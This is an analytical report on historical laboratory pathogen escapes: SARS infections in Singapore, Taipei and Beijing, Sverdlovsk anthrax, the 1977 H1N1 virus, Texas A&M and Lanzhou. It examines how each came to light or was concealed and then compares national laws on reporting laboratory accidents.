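Taiwan was not a member of WHO, so the World Health Assembly's appeal for prompt reporting did not cover it. This probably mattered less than it would have a few years later, because reporting SARS was still voluntary for members too. Taiwan's health specialists still discussed the case with WHO directly on 17 December, and WHO issued its own statement, listing the case under "Taiwan, China". Pincock, in *SARS case in lab worker*, reported that WHO confirmed receiving the report and recommended a further test in one of its reference laboratories. In January 2004 WHO sent a three-person team to Taiwan, again led by Della-Porta.

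On the day of the announcement, Singapore ordered quarantine for 70 people who had been in contact with the scientist on 9 and 10 December, and told those who had met him on the 8th to check their temperatures. DRASTIC puts the eventual number in quarantine at around 95.

Officials disagreed about whether to warn the passengers on the scientist's flight home. Taiwan's health minister said they would not be told individually, because the scientist was not thought to have been infectious. WHO said the same day that the passengers were being notified. Officials eventually traced five foreigners who had sat near the scientist and told them to watch for symptoms.

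WHO's spokesperson said the scientist had no symptoms while he was abroad, and the minister's reasoning depended on that. According to DRASTIC, he complained of tiredness and muscle pain in Singapore on 8 December. Nobody caught SARS from him, but if DRASTIC is right, the authorities based their first decision about the passengers on an incomplete account of his symptoms.

The discovery delay was 10 or 11 days, and for more than half of that time the patient suspected he had SARS. Better testing would not have shortened the delay unless he had come forward or the clinic had pressed him. Taiwan temporarily closed the laboratory, and its science council barred him from applying for research funds. WHO's team also criticised the laboratory for lacking health monitoring and for several breaches of safety and record-keeping standards.

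### Beijing

In early February 2004, two workers fell ill at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, which belonged to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Both had been doing experiments on the SARS virus. They recovered without being diagnosed.

On 7 March a 26-year-old postgraduate student from Anhui province began two weeks of work at the institute, according to CDC's *Four Possible SARS Cases Reported in China* (2004). She was studying a respiratory virus other than the SARS virus. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) give the fullest account of what followed, in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Liang and several co-authors worked for Beijing's health authorities, so they were partly judging their own response.

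The student fell ill on 25 March and travelled by train between Beijing and Anhui while she had symptoms. She infected her mother, who looked after her and died on 19 April, and a 20-year-old nurse who treated her in a Beijing hospital. The nurse infected her parents, her aunt and two patients who shared her ward.

A 31-year-old doctoral candidate from the same laboratory fell ill on 17 April. Investigators found no close contact between him and the student, so he probably caught the virus separately. Walgate's *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* quotes WHO's spokesman in Beijing, who referred to "two separate incidents".

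#### Why did it take four weeks to recognise SARS?

The nurse went to her own hospital's fever clinic. Doctors there diagnosed a lung infection, and on 8 April they decided she probably had tuberculosis. On 14 April they changed the diagnosis to severe pneumonia and sent her to a larger hospital. Doctors there first suspected SARS on 19 April, because of her X-ray. Her blood tested positive for antibodies two days later.

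China's criteria for a suspected SARS case made the mistake more likely. A patient needed either contact with a SARS patient or recent travel to an affected area. In April 2004 there was no known outbreak, and nobody had diagnosed the student, so the nurse appeared to meet neither condition. The student didn't meet either condition herself, although she had been working in a building that held the virus. The criteria also required a normal or low white blood cell count, and the nurse's was high. WHO's later definition covered laboratory workers separately.

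Hospitals across the country had filed daily SARS reports since the epidemic, but stopped on 1 April, a week after the student fell ill. Liang and colleagues partly blame her laboratory for not being alert enough to her symptoms. Seven hospitals had assessed or treated patients in open wards before anyone suspected SARS, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004).

The authorities acted quickly after the nurse tested positive. Her hospital told the district health authority on 21 April, and the health ministry reported a suspected case to WHO on 22 April. By 23 April the ministry had reported four cases and closed the institute. It also asked WHO to send a team, which was in Beijing by 28 April. WHO later praised the "remarkable speed" with which China had contained the outbreak.

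All nine patients in the outbreak were already ill by 19 April, two days before the alarm. The fast response came too late to prevent their infections, but it probably stopped the virus from spreading further.

#### How many people were infected?

Published totals for the outbreak differ, mostly because they cover different dates or groups. China had reported four cases by 23 April, eight by 26 April and nine by 28 April. The nine were the student, the doctoral candidate, the mother, the nurse and the five people the nurse infected. Seven were in Beijing and two in Anhui.

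Some of these cases were only suspected at first. China did not confirm until 30 April that the mother had died of SARS, and confirmed the sixth case on 1 May, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *First SARS death this year reported* (2004). Adding the two workers who had been ill in February gives the total of 11 in Liang and colleagues' paper and raises the number of people infected in the laboratory itself from two to four.

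The figures for contacts are harder to reconcile. The CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) lists 640 people under medical observation in Beijing and 353 in Anhui on 26 April. Liang and colleagues count 747 people in quarantine in Beijing and 115 in Anhui over about the next two weeks. "Observation" may have included people who only had to check their temperature, which would explain the CDC's higher figure for Anhui.

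#### What caused the infections?

A joint Chinese and WHO team entered the institute on 30 April and again on 4 May. WHO later reported in *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) that no single source or mistake seemed likely to explain both infections. Neither researcher was known to have worked with live SARS virus. By 18 May the outbreak was over, but the cause was still unknown. In a statement printed in USINFO's *Text* (2004), WHO warned that the exact cause might never be found and said that investigators had "serious concerns" about how the institute stored and handled the virus.

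The health ministry published its findings on 1 July. Staff at the institute had treated live virus with detergents in the level 3 laboratory to kill it, then taken it to a general laboratory for experiments. They had not tested whether the method worked and did not check individual batches. All four infected workers used the general laboratory and had been there at about the times colleagues were handling the supposedly dead virus. Genetic material from the mother's lung fluid also closely matched a strain used in that laboratory.

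This explanation fits the student and the doctoral candidate well, because neither had entered the level 3 laboratory in 2004. It is less certain for the two workers who fell ill in February, because both had done experiments on SARS virus and at least one had been in the level 3 laboratory, so they could have caught it there. WHO accepted the ministry's explanation as the most likely one but did not rule out others. It also wanted further work on whether the detergents killed the virus.

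#### The two infections in February

Investigators found the February infections by surveying the institute's staff. The infections became public with the July findings, about five months after the two workers fell ill.

This was probably the most damaging delay in the SARS cases. If the institute had tested the two workers in February, it would have known that something was wrong about a month before the student arrived. It could then have stopped the experiments, or at least checked whether the virus was dead. The student's infection led to seven other infections and one death.

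DRASTIC suspects that the institute covered up the February cases, an accusation that neither WHO nor Liang and colleagues made. The workers may simply have assumed that they had influenza, and the institute may never have asked. The institute did have a motive to stay silent. In October 2003 the health authorities had assured the public that China's SARS laboratories were safe. After the Taipei case, a senior health ministry official said on television that causing an infection through a laboratory accident would be "a crime against the people and society". Less than two months later, two of the institute's staff were ill. But the motive is weak evidence of a cover-up, because inattention would have had the same result.

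Senior officials resigned over the outbreak. The ministry also announced sanctions, which DRASTIC considers mostly symbolic.

### Why was disclosure quick in some cases and slow in others?

| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing: student | Beijing: February cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 23 August 2003 | 5 or 6 December 2003 | 15 to 22 March 2004 (estimate) | By early February 2004 |
| Diagnosis | 8 September | 16 December | 21 to 23 April | By 1 July |
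| Discovery delay | 16 days | 10 or 11 days | 30 to 39 days | Up to about 5 months |
| Notification (WHO) | Within a day | Within a day | Within 2 days | Unknown |
| Notification (people exposed) | Within a day | From the next day | From the same day or soon after | Unknown |
| Publication | Same day | Within a day | Within 2 days | On 1 July at the latest |

The student's infection date is based on the assumptions that she was infected before she left the institute on 22 March and that her incubation period was no more than ten days, which was WHO's usual maximum. Liang and colleagues give both 21 and 23 April as the date of her diagnosis.

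None of the laboratories discovered its own infections. Hospitals diagnosed the workers in Singapore and Taipei, and the Beijing outbreak was discovered through a nurse who had never worked in a laboratory. This helps explain why notification was so fast. By the time an institution learned of an infection, a hospital already had the test result, and the health authorities needed to find contacts. In Singapore and Beijing, the authorities had to quarantine people unconnected with the laboratory, which would have been hard to do in secret.

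The speed of diagnosis depended largely on whether a doctor knew where the patient worked. In Singapore, this information led to a SARS test. The nurse in Beijing could not have told her doctors about a link to a laboratory, because she did not know that a patient she had treated had caught SARS in one.

Lim and colleagues attribute all three incidents to poor laboratory practice rather than a physical failure of containment. That is broadly right, although the Singapore panel also found structural faults, and the Beijing researchers were probably infected outside the level 3 laboratory. This matters for disclosure because a failed fan may set off an alarm, but a contaminated vial or a badly treated batch of virus gives no warning, so the first sign of trouble is a sick worker.

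Laboratory infections were also easier to notice once the epidemic had ended. Lim and colleagues found it notable that nobody reported one during the epidemic, even though many laboratories were handling the virus. Perhaps there were none. But if a technician in Beijing had caught SARS in April 2003, few people would have suspected the laboratory, because the technician could have caught it almost anywhere in the city. After July 2003, a single case was international news. Laboratory infections were still somewhat harder to recognize in China, because four people in Guangdong caught SARS that winter, presumably from an environmental source.

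The governments differed most in what they disclosed about the laboratories. Singapore gave foreign experts access to the institute and published their full report, including its criticism of laboratories where nobody had been infected. In China, the ministry appointed seven experts, some from the disease control centre that ran the institute, and WHO specialists supported them. When the ministry released its findings, WHO said it had not received all the details and that the institute's practices had "yet to be thoroughly assessed".

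China was nevertheless much more open in 2004 than it had been during the original epidemic. That epidemic began in mid-November 2002, according to WHO's *Situation in China* (2003). Chinese officials did not tell WHO about 305 cases of unexplained pneumonia until February 2003, as Knobler, Mahmoud and Lemon recount in *Learning from SARS* (2004). The ministry began sending WHO daily electronic reports of cases across the country in April, according to WHO's *Flash report* (2003). By then the disease had spread abroad, and China faced widespread accusations of a cover-up.

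The epidemic left China better prepared to find and isolate patients. Beijing alone had recorded 2,521 probable cases and 193 deaths, and the health authorities had since written a manual for such emergencies. In April 2004 they took one day to report the nurse's suspected infection to WHO. The criticism of 2003 presumably made officials keener to report quickly, though the need to trace hundreds of contacts would have done so too.

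China was now more open, but it shared more about the patients than about the institute. In late April, WHO said that China was giving it detailed clinical information on every case. Two months later, WHO was still waiting for some details about the laboratory.

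## Which escapes were concealed, and how did they come out?

The authorities in Birmingham, Singapore, Taipei and Beijing announced infections within days of a positive test. But when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials admitted that there was anthrax but blamed tainted meat, and the government kept to that story until 1992.

Texas A&M University said nothing after one of its researchers caught a dangerous bacterium in 2006. Officials in the Chinese city of Lanzhou admitted an escape in 2019 but understated how many people it infected. Nobody has admitted releasing the influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence, although its genes suggest that it had been stored in a laboratory freezer.

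### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin and more rarely by eating or inhaling the bacterium. Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million inhabitants and a military microbiology plant called Compound 19. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons, so admitting a release from the plant would have raised the question of why the army was growing anthrax.

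Senior officers knew of the accident, but nobody told the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026). The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes a large public health campaign aimed partly at the wrong cause. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, officials burned meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south, and police shot stray dogs. Some measures were useful whatever the source. Clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 eligible adults in the worst-hit district, and medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. But people who had breathed in spores at work had no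 way of knowing. New cases appeared until mid-May, so giving antibiotics to everyone downwind might have saved lives.

News of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980, first in a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt and then on the front page of *The New York Times*. US agencies blamed the military plant. Soviet journals instead reported that livestock south of the city had caught anthrax and that people had fallen ill from eating or handling the animals. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented a more detailed version of this account in the United States. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to intestinal anthrax.

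Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists investigate. He and three future co-authors attended the 1988 meetings and found the meat story plausible but wanted more evidence. It was a good cover story because animals near Sverdlovsk really had died of anthrax.

#### How did the researchers trace the release?

Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They also read gravestones, studied pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and asked relatives and survivors where each patient had been in early April.

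Five patients who were army reservists helped to date the release. They lived and worked outside the affected part of the city but had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home every evening. If they inhaled the spores at the base, the release must have happened in the daytime, between the start of classes and the first illness on 4 April.

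The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days. They placed most workers at their workplaces, pensioners at their homes and reservists at the base. Sixty of the 66 fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the furthest 50 km away.

Weather records from the city's airport show that, between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, from about 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction. Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason those places should line up with one day's wind. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacterium.

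Sceptics had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the plant. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. Between 300 metres and 3 km downwind, the calculated dose along the centre of the plume falls by a factor of 40. But the plume widens, so the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only four. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores could have caused the whole outbreak.

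The researchers could not explain why no patient was younger than 24, and they interviewed no one inside Compound 19. Their method could show where and when the spores escaped, but not why they escaped or what the plant was making.

#### What ended the denial?

The official story was already in doubt when the team arrived. From 1990 Russian newspapers had published interviews with local doctors who questioned it. Officials at the plant said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no escape. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee later expressed doubt that the infection had come from the plant.

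The defector Kanatjan Alibekov gave a fuller explanation. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and he told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Western inspectors had still not visited the plant when Frontline published his account, so outsiders could not check it there.

Sverdlovsk is the main precedent for an accident in a secret state programme. The Western press reported the outbreak within a year, and American officials had the right explanation early on but could not prove it. The official denial lasted 13 years because the state controlled the plant, the medical records and access to the city. It ended only after the Soviet Union had broken up.

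### The 1977 influenza virus

The H1N1 subtype of influenza disappeared from people in 1957. Chinese laboratories isolated it again in May and June 1977, and the Soviet Union identified its first patient on 1 November, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*. That paper puts the Soviet report to WHO in December. Dhawan and colleagues put it in September, which would be before the first Soviet patient was identified, and put China's reports in May 1978, about a year after Chinese laboratories found the virus. Neither government broke the International Health Regulations, which did not then cover influenza.

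The virus spread around the world and mostly affected people under about 20, who had no immunity because they had grown up without H1N1. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so a strain that circulates for two decades should differ measurably from its ancestors. But the 1977 virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) points out that it was missing decades of evolution. The obvious explanation is that it had been kept in a freezer during that time.

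*Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*, published in *Cell* in March 2026, added genetic evidence about the 1977 virus. According to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*, the researchers compared the rates of different types of mutation across whole genomes to see how natural selection had changed. They first checked that viruses known to have been through cell cultures or laboratory animals had a recognisable pattern. The 1977 virus had the same pattern and resembled the weakened viruses in live vaccines. Storage alone would not produce that pattern, so somebody had probably been growing the virus before it escaped.

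James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, praised the finding but warned that researchers usually have samples of only a fraction of a virus's evolution (Zimmer, 2026, *The New York Times*). The finding also doesn't identify an institution or even a country.

#### Accident, vaccine trial or weapon?

*The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* considers three explanations for the strain's return: a laboratory accident, an escape from a trial of a live vaccine, and deliberate release as a weapon. It finds the evidence insufficient to choose between them. In a vaccine trial, researchers would have taken the virus out of the laboratory deliberately, and their mistake would have been not weakening it enough.

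The vaccine explanation fits the timing. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) recounts how a swine H1N1 virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in early 1976, and how the United States launched a nationwide vaccine programme that March. A Chinese or Soviet vaccine laboratory might well have responded by thawing an old H1N1 strain. Many samples of the 1977 virus, though not all, were also sensitive to temperature, a typical trait of experimental live vaccines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer that the *Cell* study was further evidence of a failed vaccine.

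The microbiologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that the virus was now thought to have come from vaccine trials in "the Far East", in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another* links this statement to conversations Palese had with Chi-Ming Chu, China's leading influenza expert. This is close to inside testimony, but it is second-hand and doesn't identify an institute.

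A natural origin is much less likely. One theory was that the virus had lain dormant in an animal. In 2006 researchers thought they had found H1N1 in meltwater from Siberian lakes, and suggested that migratory birds had brought it there. Two years later critics showed that the meltwater virus had come from a laboratory.

Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea of an accidental release at the time. Western scientists avoided discussing it to protect cooperation during the Cold War, and the idea became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010. No institution has acknowledged releasing the virus. "Concealment" may be too strong, because the people responsible may not have noticed that their virus was spreading. But once other scientists had shown how closely it matched the old strains, anyone who had recently been growing one of them had reason to wonder whether their lab was the source.

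### Texas A&M University, 2006

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M climbed into a chamber to disinfect it after an experiment that exposed mice to *Brucella*. The bacterium causes brucellosis, which brings recurring fever and can last for months but is rarely fatal. The Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that the researcher was home sick for several weeks before her own doctor diagnosed the disease. In April tests confirmed that three of her colleagues had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever.

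Both bacteria were select agents. Federal law required the university to inform CDC, but it did not. CDC inspectors visited while an employee was at home sick, and nobody at the university told them about the infection, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*.

The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit in Austin that monitored biodefence research, uncovered both events. While looking into laboratories that hoped to host a new national biodefence facility, it requested their records under Texas's public information law. According to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), the *Brucella* infection became public in April 2007, and the university reported it to CDC that month, a year after confirming it. The Q fever exposures came out in late June. The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)*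 accused the university of withholding records of them despite requests going back to October 2006.

Eddie Davis, the interim president, conceded that the university should have reported the *Brucella* case sooner. He said that none of the workers exposed to Q fever had fallen ill, and that the university had believed it had to report only confirmed illnesses. That belief might explain why it didn't report the Q fever exposures, but not why it delayed for a year over the *Brucella* case, which was a confirmed illness. A prompt report would have exposed two violations that the university later admitted. The infected researcher had no authorisation to work with *Brucella*, and the laboratory had no clearance for the experiments.

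On 30 June 2007, CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all work with select agents, the broadest suspension it had ever imposed on a laboratory. It then sent 18 investigators. According to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), they found that three vials were missing and that unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times.

In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine for violations involving select agents. Earlier fines had mostly been between $12,000 and $50,000, and the university had first proposed $10,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. But the rules allowed $500,000 per violation, and a government spokesman counted more than a dozen, so the fine could have exceeded $6 million.

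CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that Edward Hammond thought publicity had been the university's heaviest penalty. Hammond had directed the Sunshine Project, which had suspended its operations earlier that month.

### Lanzhou, 2019

Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, a factory in Lanzhou that made brucellosis vaccine for livestock used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. Live *Brucella* escaped through the exhaust, and the wind carried it over the neighbouring Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute. Residents began to develop fevers and joint pain around September.

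On 28 November two students at the institute tested positive for antibodies. More positives followed, and worried students went to hospitals to be tested. The factory stopped making the vaccine on 7 December. On 26 December the provincial and city authorities published a joint notice that identified the factory as the source.

The discovery delay was therefore at least 100 days from the last day of the release, and the public waited another 28 days for an official explanation. The company may have known sooner. Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reports that the company at first covered up the leak, but does not report when the company learned of it.

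The December notice was fairly open about the cause but badly wrong about the scale. Officials said that the wind had carried the bacteria only a limited distance, that there would not be large numbers of positive tests, and that small doses of the weakened vaccine strain would not harm people. When 22 people at Lanzhou University tested positive, officials linked six to the institute and attributed the rest to the normal level of brucellosis in the district.

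The official count then grew more than fiftyfold in under a year. The later figures come from Caixin, *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (National Health Commission of China, 2020) and *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated* (China Daily, 2020).

| Date | People tested | Positive | Did officials publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2019 | About 4,000 | 203 | Yes |
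| End of February 2020 | Unknown | More than 3,000 | No |
| 15 September 2020 | Almost 22,000 | 3,245 | Yes |
| Early November 2020 | 55,000 | 6,620 | Yes |
| 30 November 2020 | About 70,000 | 10,528 | Yes, on 3 December |

Most of this growth probably came from wider testing rather than new infections. The factory had stopped making the vaccine, and there is no evidence that brucellosis spreads between people. The city government also said it had extended testing to workers, temporary residents and people who had moved away. Wider testing is a reasonable explanation for the autumn rise, but it doesn't explain the silence between February and September.

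Reporters at Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, found the February figure. More than 2,500 of the people who had tested positive by February lived near the factory. The city's health commission published its new total on 15 September, a day after Caixin's investigation appeared, according to Caixin's *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020).

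Because of the delay, thousands of people missed the period when treatment works best, and some were left with a chronic illness. Patients told Caixin that doctors seemed strangely reluctant to diagnose brucellosis or treat it aggressively. The company had a financial motive for keeping the case count low. Its market value fell by about $248 million on the day the new total came out, roughly 20 times the $12 million it later agreed to pay the victims.

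### Why did concealment fail?

In Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou, too many people fell ill for anyone to hide the disease. But a hospital can detect an outbreak without learning its source, and officials can influence what doctors are told and what they diagnose. The KGB took the medical files in Sverdlovsk, but relatives still remembered where the victims had worked.

Records requests can uncover an event too small for any hospital to recognise as an outbreak. Without such requests, Texas A&M's infections would probably have stayed secret. The Sunshine Project also read the minutes of biosafety committees and found nine other accidents at level 3 laboratories across the United States, four of which exposed workers. Records requests only work where the law gives outsiders access and somebody has written the accident down.

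Insiders and defectors can explain what happened inside a laboratory, but their testimony often comes years late and is hard to check. Genetic evidence doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, and it can improve with time. The case against a natural origin for the 1977 virus, for example, was stronger in 2026 than ever before. But genetic evidence was so useful in that case because the virus was decades out of date. It might reveal very little if a laboratory released a strain that was already circulating.

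All four cases are known because concealment failed at least partly. Without the successful concealments, nobody can calculate how often concealment works or how long it usually lasts. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found that most known incidents had come out only in retrospect, often because somebody else revealed them. A review of medical papers in 2019 had found only three of the 71 events in its catalogue. (The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, so it cannot count as evidence either way.)

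The known cases are also probably not typical. They tend to involve many victims, an unusual strain or a country with strong public-records laws. If the wind in Sverdlovsk had carried the spores over empty countryside, there might have been no outbreak, and without Texas's public information law, the researcher's brucellosis might never have become public. These four failed concealments are therefore no reason to think that concealment usually fails.

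## What must laboratories report, and how much goes unreported?

Texas A&M broke a federal law in 2006 when it failed to report that one of its researchers had brucellosis. The advisory group that oversaw Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory in Birmingham had no such law to rely on. Several countries now require laboratories to report accidents, and some passed these laws because of the infections in Birmingham, Singapore and Beijing. The resulting reports are the best regular evidence of how often laboratories expose or infect people, but they cover only some laboratories and only the accidents that somebody noticed.

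### What does the law require?

| Rules | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin, including any exposure of a worker | Immediately, then a full form within 7 days | Health or agriculture department | Loss of registration, civil fine |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations in genetic engineering research | Immediately for exposures at biosafety level 2 or above, otherwise 30 days | NIH | Loss of NIH funding |
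| Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Accidental release, missing pathogens, and incidents that may have caused disease | Without delay | Public Health Agency of Canada | Fine, loss of licence |
| Great Britain's accident reporting regulations (2013) | Actual or possible escape of an agent likely to cause severe illness, and infections caught at work | Without delay, with a written report on an escape within 10 days | Health and Safety Executive | Prosecution, with a fine or prison |
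| China's laboratory biosafety regulations (2004) | Theft, loss or leak of a highly pathogenic microbe in storage or transport, and laboratory infections diagnosed by a hospital | 2 hours | Local health or veterinary authority | Warning, or dismissal and prosecution if disease spreads |

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US list of those that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The regulation on these agents, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires immediate notice "upon discovery" of a release. A release counts if the agent gets past a primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet, or exposes a worker. The wording doesn't support Texas A&M's claim that it had to report only confirmed illnesses.

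The US health department's inspector general describes the reporting procedure in *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (HHS OIG, 2018). Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release "immediately", which means within 24 hours. The first notice must name the agent and the place, and for a release it must estimate how many people may have been exposed. A laboratory should send the notice even if it is unsure whether anything happened. The complete form is due seven calendar days after discovery, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Officials then decide whether a release took place, and may inspect the laboratory.

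Penalties are rare. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one institution to the agriculture department's investigators and notified the FBI of 14 matters.

The NIH Guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that receive NIH money for such research. A privately funded company can fall outside them, as can a university group that studies an unmodified microbe. Neither West Nile virus nor the bacterium that causes tuberculosis was on the select agent list in 2024, so a technician could catch either one without the NIH Guidelines or the select agent rules requiring a report.

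Canada's reporting rules are broader. Any laboratory that deliberately works with microbes in risk group 2 or above needs a licence, and risk group 2 includes common causes of food poisoning such as *Salmonella*. Licence holders must report exposures as well as infections. The main gap is in hospitals. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* that work on patients' blood and other original specimens is exempt, though the authorities strongly recommend reporting accidents there too. British employers must also report infections caught at work, so Balbontin and colleagues overstate the difference when they call mandatory reporting of laboratory-acquired infections unique to Canada.

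#### What changed after Birmingham and SARS?

Britain promised compulsory controls after Janet Parker's death. They came in 1981, when new regulations required laboratories to notify the Health and Safety Executive before keeping or handling the most dangerous pathogens. This addressed the failure in Birmingham more directly than accident reporting could have, because the laboratory had kept the government poorly informed about its work but may have had no accident to report.

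Britain's current duty to report accidents dates from 2013. It includes near misses, because it applies to any incident that "could have resulted" in an escape. It covers only agents likely to cause severe illness, so a laboratory would probably still not have to report an accident like the one in 1977, when one of Bedson's staff dropped a tray of vaccinia.

Singapore passed its Biological Agents and Toxins Act in 2005, two years after the review panel recommended a national law. The Act restricts who may hold dangerous agents and requires high-containment laboratories to be certified. Operators must report accidents to the health ministry, and serious breaches of the Act can bring fines or prison.

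China's State Council issued its regulations in November 2004, about six months after the Beijing outbreak ended. Garbuglia and colleagues say that later updates gave more detail on staff safety, but the original text already addressed two of the failures in Beijing. If a worker develops symptoms that might come from a highly pathogenic microbe in the laboratory, the head of the laboratory must inform the institution's infection control staff and send someone with the worker to a doctor. Nobody did this for the two workers at the virology institute in February 2004. A hospital that diagnoses a laboratory infection must also tell the local health authority within two hours.

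These deadlines start only when someone discovers the problem, so they could not have helped much in Singapore, where the student did not know that he had handled the SARS virus. In Taipei, a duty to report the spill at once could have saved ten days, but only if the scientist had obeyed it despite his fear of disgrace.

Many countries have no comparable rules. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 level 3 laboratories in 149 countries. Of the 34 African countries with at least one, 32 lack biosafety legislation or compulsory training.

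### Did the 2025 order and the 2026 policy change incident reporting in the United States?

Recent US measures govern which experiments may go ahead but add no duty to report accidents. Executive Order 14292, signed in May 2025, suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function". The term covers experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, turns this suspension into a permanent system that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body.

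NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) refers to "enhanced review and reporting requirements", which apply to the research itself and not to accidents. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function work, the lead researcher must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. For example, she must report it if a virus unexpectedly starts to spread more easily between laboratory animals. If she then pricks her finger with the same virus, the policy adds nothing to her existing duties.

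The policy is stricter than the accident laws in one respect, because it can penalise researchers for failing to recognise dangerous work as well as for failing to report it. They can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions must also report each year on such research funded from other sources. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

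At the beginning of December 2026, the government had adopted the policy but was still phasing it in. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November 2026 as the starting date, which matches the 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance to institutions. But agencies have until 16 January 2027 to write the requirements into grants and contracts, and institutions have until the same date to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in effect until the new guidance and the review body are both in place.

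A separate proposal from September 2026 would change the select agent rules for pathogens found where nobody had registered them. In 2014, for instance, staff found boxes of vials from 1946 to 1964, some containing smallpox virus, in an unsecured government storeroom on the NIH campus in Bethesda. At present the finder reports such a discovery on the form for thefts, losses and releases. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, the proposed rule would create a form for discoveries and make clear that anyone holding an unregistered select agent must report it immediately, unless an exemption applies.

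### Infections that never reach the journals

The review by Blacksell and colleagues counted 309 infected people worldwide from 2000 to 2021, or 14 a year. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories by Willemarck and colleagues found 94 infections between 2007 and 2012. That is almost 16 a year in a country with less than 0.2% of the world's population.

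The two studies counted different things. The worldwide review could include only infections that somebody had found interesting enough to write about. The Belgian researchers surveyed laboratory workers anonymously, so the workers had less to fear from answering. *Salmonella* caused 23% of the Belgian infections, and an infection that gives a laboratory worker a few days of diarrhoea is rarely worth publishing.

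Neither figure is a true rate. The Belgian survey relied on memory and on respondents' own judgement that they had caught the infection at work, and people with an infection to report may have been more likely to reply. But the survey also missed infections among those who did not answer, and Willemarck and colleagues thought that mild or symptomless infections would usually go unnoticed. Anyone scaling up from those replies to a yearly total has to guess how the laboratories that did not answer compare with those that did.

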